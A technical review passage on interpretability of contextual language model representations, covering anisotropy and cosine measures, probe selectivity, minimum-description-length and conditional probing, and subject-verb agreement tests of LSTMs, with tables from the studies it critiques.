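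Rogue dimensions can dominate cosine similarity even when the network hardly uses them to predict words. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosines made very little difference. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on the cosines and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

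### How much a fixed vector explains

Ethayarajh claims that, after the correction, a static vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors at every layer of all three networks. This would make static vectors very poor replacements for contextual ones. But the printed formula for maximum explainable variance can't produce the reported numbers.

At ELMo's layer 0, a static vector is a perfect replacement, so the formula gives 100%. Yet Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% at all layers of ELMo, even before the correction.

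GPT-2's numbers have the same problem. Take $n$ vectors of length 1 whose average cosine is $c$. The sum $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ is then $n$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $n$ times the squared length of the average vector, so

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\ \ge\ c+\frac{1-c}{n}.$$

The ratio can't be lower than the average cosine, $c$. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word were more similar than that. The uncorrected ratio should therefore be above 60%, but Ethayarajh reports about 30%. If the vectors differ in length, the lower bound becomes an average cosine that gives longer vectors more weight, which is unlikely to be as low as half of $c$.

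The most likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted the word's average vector at some point, as principal component analysis normally does. This can greatly change the result. Suppose a word occurs 200 times, and each occurrence's vector has the value 3 along one shared direction and either 1 or −1 along one of 100 other perpendicular directions, with each of the 200 possibilities occurring once. Each vector has a squared length of $3^2+1^2=10$, and the shared direction accounts for 9 of it, so the printed formula gives 90%. Subtracting the average removes the shared part, and what remains divides evenly among the 100 other directions, so the largest share is 1%.

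On this reading, the 5% describes variation around a word's average vector. A static vector never varies, so it could not explain any of that variation, and the 5% doesn't limit how well a static vector could replace the contextual ones. The inequality is a better guide, because it means that the best single direction accounts for at least as much as the raw self-similarity. For a word with a self-similarity of 0.7, that would be at least 70%, although some of it would be common to all words and not specific to this one.

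Ethayarajh also uses the 5% figure to argue that the networks don't simply assign one vector to each sense of a word. Whether this follows depends on which direction the calculation used. If it used the direction of greatest variation around the average, two tight clusters for "mouse" would put almost all the variation on the line between them, so a low figure would be evidence against such clusters. If it used a direction close to the average vector itself, the clusters could differ along another direction without raising the figure.

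There is some evidence for the latter. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's vectors as a new static vector and tested it on nine standard benchmarks. These static vectors did well, which would be surprising if the components had excluded the average. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) also reports that the average of contextual vectors has almost the same direction as their first principal component.

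The table gives scores on three of the nine benchmarks. The SimLex-999 and WS353 scores are correlations with human ratings of how similar or related two words are, and the Google set consists of analogies.

| Source of the static vector | SimLex-999 | WS353 | Google analogies | Benchmarks on which it beats GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.189 | – |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.170 | 5 of 9 |
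| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.215 | 0.272 | 0.130 | 5 of 9 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 7 of 9 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.184 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 1 of 9 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.020 | 1 of 9 |

Layer 1 does better than the top layer on seven of the nine benchmarks for ELMo, all nine for BERT and eight for GPT-2. This fits other evidence that information about the word itself is easiest to recover near the bottom of a network. The results also show that a fixed vector retains much of what is in the contextual ones, however the 5% figure is interpreted.

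The comparison with GloVe is less reliable than the ranking of the layers, whose vectors all came from the same sentences. GloVe solved only 19% of the Google analogies in Ethayarajh's test, but 78% to 79% when Peters and colleagues used the same kind of test. Something in Ethayarajh's set-up must have lowered the score, perhaps a vocabulary limited to words from the SemEval sentences.

### Explanations of anisotropy

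Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it. An older explanation is that the training objective causes the anisotropy. A language model learns by raising the score of the correct token and lowering the scores of the others. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction, and all the vectors end up with a shared offset from the origin.

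Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens explain anisotropy by studying networks that should be less affected by them. Transformers that read and predict characters or bytes were anisotropic in at least one layer, and some were more anisotropic than ordinary models. Speech models were also anisotropic, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. So were some of the Transformers trained on images, though two others had low average cosines. Neither rare words nor language itself can therefore be the only cause of anisotropy.

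Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention causes anisotropy. They added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained Transformer layer and found that the larger this vector was, the more the layer's attention concentrated on a few positions. They then followed a BERT model through its training and found that the average query and key vectors drifted along a common line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. Larger products between queries and keys make concentrated attention easier, so training may produce anisotropy because it favours such attention.

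Godey and colleagues state that they show a correlation and don't identify causes. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested were isotropic, which fits their proposal. ELMo fits it less well, because its contextual layers are LSTMs without self-attention, and Ethayarajh found them anisotropic too. Self-attention may explain why Transformers are so anisotropic, but the anisotropy of recurrent networks must have some other source.

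Part of the disagreement in this literature is about what anisotropy means. If a cloud of vectors is perfectly round but far from the origin, all the cosines are high. If it is centred on the origin but nearly flat, the average cosine is 0 even though the vectors use few of the available directions. *IsoScore* (2021) measures how evenly vectors use the directions, so it detects flatness but not distance from the origin. By this measure, contextual vectors use the space very unevenly, but earlier and later layers do not differ significantly. Ethayarajh's finding that anisotropy rises with depth is therefore about average cosines.

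Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that the vectors form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and that they are isotropic when this structure is taken into account. According to *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021), this local isotropy suggests that the networks already make full use of their embedding space. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, confirmed the result only in part. After they divided the vectors into clusters and centred each cluster, BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it. They suggest that their GPT-2 result differs from that of Cai and colleagues because the two studies measured isotropy differently.

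Recent work gives reasons to doubt that isotropy is a good general goal. High anisotropy had looked like a defect at first because making static vectors more isotropic improved their performance. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and so conflicts with linear classification. For example, a linear probe for part of speech works best when nouns and verbs occupy separate regions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy probably depends on the task, and that recent text embedding models vary it by task.

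### Context-specificity and meaning

The variety of a word's contexts, rather than the number of its senses, seems to drive most of the variation in its representations. Across ELMo's layers, Ethayarajh found the lowest self-similarity for "and", "of", "the", "to" and the possessive ending "'s", which occur in a great variety of sentences but don't have many dictionary senses. The fall in self-similarity is therefore weak evidence that upper layers encode meaning, even though the sense of a word depends on its context.

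Self-similarity measures how much a word's vector changes between contexts but not what the change encodes. The vector for "the" could vary because it stores the neighbouring words, the position in the sentence, the grammar of the phrase or a prediction of the next noun. An untrained LSTM would also have context-specific vectors, because it mixes neighbouring words into them, but Ethayarajh did not include one for comparison. Still, neighbouring words alone are unlikely to explain why ELMo's layer 2 is more context-specific than layer 1, since Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers recovered them less accurately from layer 2.

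A word's vectors can be highly context-specific and still group by sense. The vectors for "mouse" could differ in every sentence yet form one loose group for the rodent and another for the device. ELMo's results on word sense suggest that such groups exist to some extent. Showing that they exist requires sense labels, which Ethayarajh's three measures don't use.

Cosines can also hide meaning that is present. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosine between two words with human ratings of their similarity, using four collections of word pairs and averaging each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences. With the original vectors, agreement with the ratings was often poor in the final layers. They then standardised each dimension, subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

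$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardising the vectors gives every dimension the same influence. Agreement improved at almost every layer of the four Transformers, and the later layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. The apparent loss of word meaning towards the top of these networks was therefore largely due to a few dimensions' effect on the cosine. Peters and colleagues' tests of word sense and coreference in biLMs also used distances or cosines without standardising the vectors, so differences in scale between dimensions may have affected their ranking of the layers.

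## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A trained probe is less sensitive than a cosine to a few large dimensions, because it learns how much weight to give each one. But because a probe learns, high accuracy at predicting parts of speech can mean either that the vectors contain them in an easily readable form or that the probe has memorised which words go with which tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise, and their results cast doubt on the ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers.

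### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task uses the same sentences and set of labels as a linguistic task, but assigns the labels at random. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. If "play" is assigned "preposition", it counts as a preposition in both "the play" and "they play". Grammatical information does not help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. For words that were not in the training data, it can do no better than guessing.

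Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose that in "The critic praised the play", "the" is randomly tagged as an adverb, "critic" as a preposition, "praised" as a noun and "play" as a determiner. A probe that correctly predicts all five real tags, but only the random tags of "play" and both occurrences of "the", scores 100% on the real tags and 60% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 40 points. A more powerful probe might memorise the random tags of all four words and score 100% on both tasks, for a selectivity of 0. Its perfect score on the real tags would be weak evidence about the vectors, since it does equally well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

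On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra capacity hardly improved the tagging, but it let the probe memorise most of the vocabulary, so selectivity fell from 26.0 to 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most common way to limit probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

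The two probes also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular names as plural if they ended in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and for names, which would mean the error came from the probe rather than from ELMo. The linear probe made this mistake less often, but it more often labelled adjectives as nouns.

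### Selectivity on ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang then compared the two contextual layers with each other and with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's layer 0 vectors. They tested probes on part of speech and on picking out each word's parent in the dependency tree from all the words in the sentence. In the control version of the parent task, each vocabulary word follows one fixed rule, linking always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. The table gives accuracy, with selectivity in brackets. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a learned matrix.

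| Task and probe | Untrained LSTM | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| Part of speech, hidden layer | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
| Parent word, bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| Parent word, hidden layer | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

A linear probe for part of speech is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, so probes there can use it to predict the tag. Kunz and Kuhlmann's evidence supports this, as their classifiers identified a word from its own vector 85.0% of the time at layer 0, 81.5% at layer 1 and 72.9% at layer 2.

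Higher selectivity does not mean that layer 2 encodes parts of speech better, though. Its advantage has two components, the difference in tagging accuracy and the difference in control accuracy:

$$31.4-26.0=(96.6-97.2)+(71.2-65.2)=-0.6+6.0.$$

Layer 2's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its lower control score. A layer can therefore become more selective by losing information about word identity, even if it encodes no more grammar. Selectivity offers another explanation for layer 1's small lead in accuracy, but it doesn't show that layer 2 encodes grammar better.

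For parent words, the paper's text describes layer 2 as more selective than layer 1 with every probe, but its table shows layer 1 half a point ahead with the bilinear probe. The two layers are close in selectivity, even though layer 1 is 5.2 points more accurate.

With a linear probe, the untrained LSTM tags almost as accurately as layer 2, but its selectivity is 10.8 points lower. Both trained layers are more selective than the untrained network in every row.

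*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. Random labels depend on word identity, which the vectors contain, so the score also reflects the vectors. The paper's own probe, which feeds prompts to the language model, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. Judged by selectivity, it would rank last in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

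### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels, as well as how accurate the final predictions are. They imagine a sender who has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. Online coding works as follows:

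1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and its training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using the vectors. With $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both sides train the same probe on that block. Because they start from the same weights and use the same data, they get identical probes, and the sender never has to transmit the weights.
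4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
5. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until nothing is left to send.

If the blocks end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

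$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for the labels.

For example, suppose there are eight words and four possible labels. The first two labels take 2 bits each. If the probe then gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.5, they take 1 bit each. If it gives each of the last four 0.8 after retraining, they take about 0.32 bits each, and the total is about 7.3 bits. With another layer's vectors, the probe might learn more slowly, giving 0.25 to each of the next two labels and 0.5 to each of the last four, for a total of 12 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all eight words, but the code is shorter for the layer from which the labels are easier to learn.

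Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
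| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's identity fully determines its random tag but not its real one. The code length still separates the two tasks correctly, because the probe needs many more examples to learn the random tags. The variational code, which removes unnecessary parts of the probe, also separates them. At layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

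Layer 1 has the shortest code for real tags, and layer 2's is about 20% longer. Averaged over the 950,028 training words, the code length is roughly 0.10 bits per word for layer 1 and 0.12 for layer 2, compared with about 5.5 bits for a tag sent without any probe. This difference is small, but it is more stable than the difference in accuracy. Layer 1 was more accurate with one random start for the probe (97.48% to 97.31%), and layer 2 was more accurate with another (97.48% to 97.38%). The code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different over five random starts. All five used the same pretrained ELMo, however, so they do not show whether the layers of a retrained ELMo would have the same ranking.

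### Code lengths for seven tasks

Voita and Titov also measured code lengths for seven edge-probing tasks on ELMo and on a random encoder that kept ELMo's layer 0. The two untrained layers had almost the same code lengths, so the table shows only the first. The values are again online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
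| Part of speech | 462 | 192 | 216 | 294 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 570 | 680 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 74 | 82 | 106 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 26 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 | 245 | 365 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 | 55 | 65 |
| Relation classification | 15.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Training shortens the code for every task, which supports the claim that much of the usefulness of ELMo's contextual layers comes from word prediction. But the two codes give different estimates of how much the architecture contributes. For constituents, the random encoder provides 12% of layer 1's saving over layer 0 in the online code and 53% in the variational code. For coreference, the random encoder's variational code is slightly shorter than that of ELMo's trained layer 2, but its online code is much longer.

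Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks holds for the variational code but not for the online code, which is slightly shorter at layer 2 for named entities and relation classification. Accuracy on those two tasks is also higher at layer 2. Neither code shows a clear division between syntax and semantics across the layers. In the online code, layer 2 keeps 81% to 92% of layer 1's saving in code length on the three syntactic tasks, 80% on semantic roles and little more than half on coreference. If layer 2 specialised in meaning, it should keep more of the saving on semantic roles and coreference.

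### Can a layer add information?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise the more basic objection that if probing measures the mutual information between vectors and labels, no layer can contain more information about a label than the original sentence does.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be the sentence together with the position of a word, $R$ the vector that a layer computes for that word, and $T$ its label. The network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, so for anyone who already knows $S$, learning $R$ adds nothing, and $I(T;R\mid S)=0$. The information that $S$ and $R$ jointly provide about $T$ can therefore be written in two ways:

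$$I(T;S,R)=I(T;S)+I(T;R\mid S)=I(T;S),$$

$$I(T;S,R)=I(T;R)+I(T;S\mid R)\ \ge\ I(T;R).$$

Together they give the data-processing inequality, $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$.

Pimentel and colleagues go further, arguing that if no two words in context ever have exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector. Then $I(T;S\mid R)=0$, and the vector contains exactly as much information as the sentence. This would be true of both of ELMo's contextual layers and of an untrained network with equally distinct vectors, so this measure could not rank them.

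Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. Any probe's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue that researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, a probe that learns the task does not differ from one that extracts the structure. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

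Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information about part of speech multilingual BERT contains, compared with fastText, a set of static word vectors. For each estimate on BERT, they trained 50 deep probes and used the best. In six of eleven languages, BERT seemed to contain no more information than fastText, and usually slightly less. In theory it can't contain less, since BERT's vector also determines which word it represents. The researchers attribute the result to limited training data, so even the most powerful probes were affected by how easily they could learn from the vectors.

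For dependency labels, BERT improved on fastText in every language, by at most 12% (in English). That percentage is relative to the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits per label. fastText's static vectors leave 1.00 bit of that uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so context removes more than half of what the words alone leave unexplained.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong goal because it ignores the work needed to use the information. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but it's useless to anyone without the key. Likewise, a system that gave every sentence a different number would preserve all the information about its grammar, while leaving a probe with all the work. They therefore measure usable information, which allows only predictions from a chosen family of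 functions $\mathcal V$, such as linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[R](T)\big].$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the uncertainty without the vector. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can turn a complicated pattern into one that a linear function can use.

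This answers the objection, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that research focus on ease of extraction. But this answer also limits what the layer studies can claim. A higher linear-probe score at layer 1 than at layer 2 means that a linear function can use the information more easily at layer 1, not that the network discarded it by layer 2.

### What a layer adds to the word

Conditional probing tests Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity explains layer 1's lead over layer 2 on part of speech. It gives the probe the layer 0 vector along with the contextual one, then subtracts the score of a probe given only layer 0. Word identity is harder to read from layer 2, but this no longer lowers layer 2's score because the probe can get the word from layer 0.

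The table gives the results for ELMo in bits of usable information. The ordinary gain is the score of a contextual layer on its own minus that of layer 0.

| Label | Ordinary gain, layer 1 | Ordinary gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
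| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 still leads on part of speech, but by half as much, so easier access to word identity explains only part of the original difference. For dependency labels, the lead falls by less than a third. Layer 1 also leads on sentiment (whether a whole sentence is positive or negative), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that meaning is encoded in higher layers. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that layer 0 lacks persists into much deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested.

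### Learning from neighbouring words

Conditioning on the word itself does not show how much a probe relies on the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann, who recovered neighbouring words from ELMo's vectors, propose the "context-only hypothesis" that a probe uses only the identities of those words. They argue that researchers should be able to reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure. Neither a control task nor a lexical baseline can be used to reject it, because the control task's random labels are unrelated to the neighbouring words and the baseline has no information about them.

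Kunz and Kuhlmann also doubt that limiting a probe's training data solves the problem. If a contextual layer made syntax easy to find, its advantage should be largest when the probe has few examples. They found the reverse for dependency labels in BERT, where layer 0 beat layer 6 until the probe had more than about 1,000 examples. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes on layer 0 learned simple cases faster, such as the link between "the" and its noun.

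The length of the vectors affected these comparisons too. In this experiment, ELMo's layer 0 vectors had 512 numbers and its layer 1 vectors had 1,024, and layer 1 did better at every training size. But when Kunz and Kuhlmann wrote each layer 0 vector twice in a row, which adds no information, layer 0 did better than layer 1 up to about 2,000 examples. A measure that favors fast learning, such as online code length, could have the same problem. Voita and Titov avoided it in their part-of-speech test by using 1,024-number vectors at every layer.

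The hypothesis offers another explanation for the order of tasks in BERT. Adjacent words were easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away from layers 5 and 6. Part of speech, which depends mostly on adjacent words, would then peak low in the network, and tasks that need a wider context would peak higher. In ELMo, neighbours are easier to recover from layer 1 than from layer 2, which would also explain why layer 1 did better on nearly all of Liu and colleagues' datasets.

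Yet neighbouring words can't explain everything, as the results on long dependencies and untrained networks showed. Kunz and Kuhlmann also concede that no sharp boundary separates useful features from linguistic structure. Their evidence gives more reason to doubt that a high probe score means the network stores a syntax tree than to doubt that training makes grammatical labels easier to predict.

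### Limits of the data

The control-task, description-length and conditional-probing experiments on ELMo used only English. Hewitt and Liang's data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the ELMo model in the edge-probing tests was trained mostly on news. A study of 13 languages by Kulmizev and colleagues suggests that results may differ elsewhere, because layer 2 gave the best single-layer dependency trees.

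Later research has not corrected this imbalance. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformers. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and most of the articles test English. Accuracy varies by language, rising by about 7 points with each step up a scale of how much digital data and software a language has.

Researchers also tend to choose syntactic labels. Graichen and colleagues found far more work on parts of speech, phrases, dependencies and agreement than on phenomena that combine syntax with meaning, such as coreference and negation. The early ELMo studies have a similar gap. They used millions of labelled words to test the lower end of the supposed order, but only a few semantic tasks, some of them small, to test the upper end.

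Another limit is that edge probing gives the probe the correct spans. Probes with a hidden layer that had to find a word's parent scored 3.0 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2. When Voita and Titov supplied both words and the probe only had to name the relation between them, layer 1's lead was 1.2 points. The two tests also differ in other ways, but supplying the answer to the harder half of a task could easily hide differences between layers.

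### Controls on current models

Li and Subramani also applied control tasks to their 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, assigning a random label to each distinct word form. Selectivity for inflection was about 40 to 60 points across models and languages and stayed positive throughout the networks. Linear probes were again more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

For lemmas, selectivity was close to zero at every depth, so the high accuracy in the early layers came mostly from recognising word forms, not from grouping "walk" with "walked". The test is severe, though, because a word form usually has only one lemma, which lets a probe solve both the real task and the control task by memorising a list.

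*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify tokens best in the earliest layers of current models. Accuracy falls in the middle layers, partly recovers later and drops again near the end. When a grammar probe's raw accuracy differs between layers, the difference may therefore partly reflect how easily words can be identified in each layer.

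*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the structural probe recovered dependency trees best in the first half of the layers in most of the models it tested. These scores have no control score subtracted, so they don't show why the probe works best there.

A recent proposal combines the lexical baseline with the data-processing inequality. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input allows. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

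$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

In one experiment, Garg trained Transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and then changed the kind of data. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score did not show that the network's representation had become worse. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what large language models represent, including geography and truth. Some held up, while the input text alone largely explained others. The work is a preprint and does not rank layers by linguistic task, but the same reasoning applies to such rankings. A probe for coreference may score lower than one for part of speech because the sentence itself leaves more doubt about the answer.

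### Early results after each control

The table compares the early results on ELMo with the three controls that researchers applied to its layers.

| Early result | Selectivity | Description length | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 is better than layer 2 for part of speech | Reversed | Holds | Holds, with half the lead |
| Layer 1 is better for dependencies | Depends on the probe | Holds | Holds |
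| Layer 1 is better for coreference | Not tested | Holds | Not tested |
| Trained layers are better than untrained ones | Holds | Holds, except for coreference at layer 2 in one code | Not tested |
| Layer 2 is better for word sense | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The benefit of training has the broadest support because it appears on both syntactic and semantic tasks and under two very different measures. Layer 1's advantage on syntax is also fairly well supported for English, but its lead on part of speech is so small that it depends on how one treats word identity.

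The evidence for semantics in the upper layers is much weaker. None of the three controls covers word sense, the task on which ELMo's layer 2 originally did better. These studies also don't include the 4-layer LSTM, the Transformer or the gated CNN that Peters and colleagues used to argue for an order "independent of architecture", so the ranking of part of speech, phrases and coreference in those models still rests on the original scores.

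## Whether the models use the structure that probes find

A probe can recover a grammatical label from a network's vectors even if the network never uses that information to predict words. To look for evidence that networks do use it, researchers have tested language models on sentences where the right prediction depends on grammar, and have altered a model's internal vectors to see whether the model's predictions change.

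### The agreement test

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned such sentences into a test. The language model processes the words before the verb, and it passes if

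$$P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})>P(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet}).$$

A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail.

Sentences with attractors are a more useful test because most sentences are too easy. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM directly to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but a version given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. With four attractors, the error rate rose to 17.6% for the full LSTM and to as high as 84% for the noun-only version.

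An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict words did much worse, with 6.78% errors overall and results below chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger Google language model, with two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each, trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. It chose the wrong verb form 28.5% of the time when there was one attractor, and with four it did worse than a rule that always answers "singular", so size was not the main problem. They concluded that word prediction alone doesn't teach an LSTM this kind of grammar. The result is relevant to ELMo, whose design is a smaller version of this Google model.

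### Nonsense sentences

A model can also pass the test without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such clues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the meaning doesn't favour "finds" over "find".

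The models were two-layer LSTMs with 650 units per layer, trained to predict words in 90 million words of Wikipedia text per language. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show the accuracy of simpler models on the nonsense sentences.

| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | LSTM limited to five-word windows | Always the more frequent form |
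|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 54.0 |

The LSTM scored between 7 and 14 points lower on the nonsense sentences, so it relied partly on meaning or familiar word combinations, but it still did far better than the frequency rule. Italian speakers on the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, about three points above the LSTM on each. In Hebrew and Russian, the five-word LSTM did almost as well as the full one, probably because the five words often included the word that determined the form. English provides better evidence of long-distance grammar, since unlimited context added 16 points. However, the English test has only 41 original sentences, each with nine nonsense versions.

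Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the earlier Wikipedia test. It greatly outperformed Google's much larger model and came close to the LSTM trained directly on verb number. They credit careful tuning, but the training text may also have helped, since their model was trained on Wikipedia and Google's mostly on news. The result overturns the conclusion that models can't learn agreement from word prediction. Across the 68 LSTMs they trained for each language, those with lower perplexity also tended to be better at agreement, so learning grammar seems to help a model predict words.

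### Constructed sentence pairs

Ordinary text contains few difficult sentences of any one type, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of English sentences from templates. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar. The model passes if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. Marvin and Linzen trained one LSTM with Gulordava and colleagues' design and training text, and a second that also learned to predict supertags.

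| Test, with the word in question in bold | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author **laughs** | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 55 | 56 | 87 |

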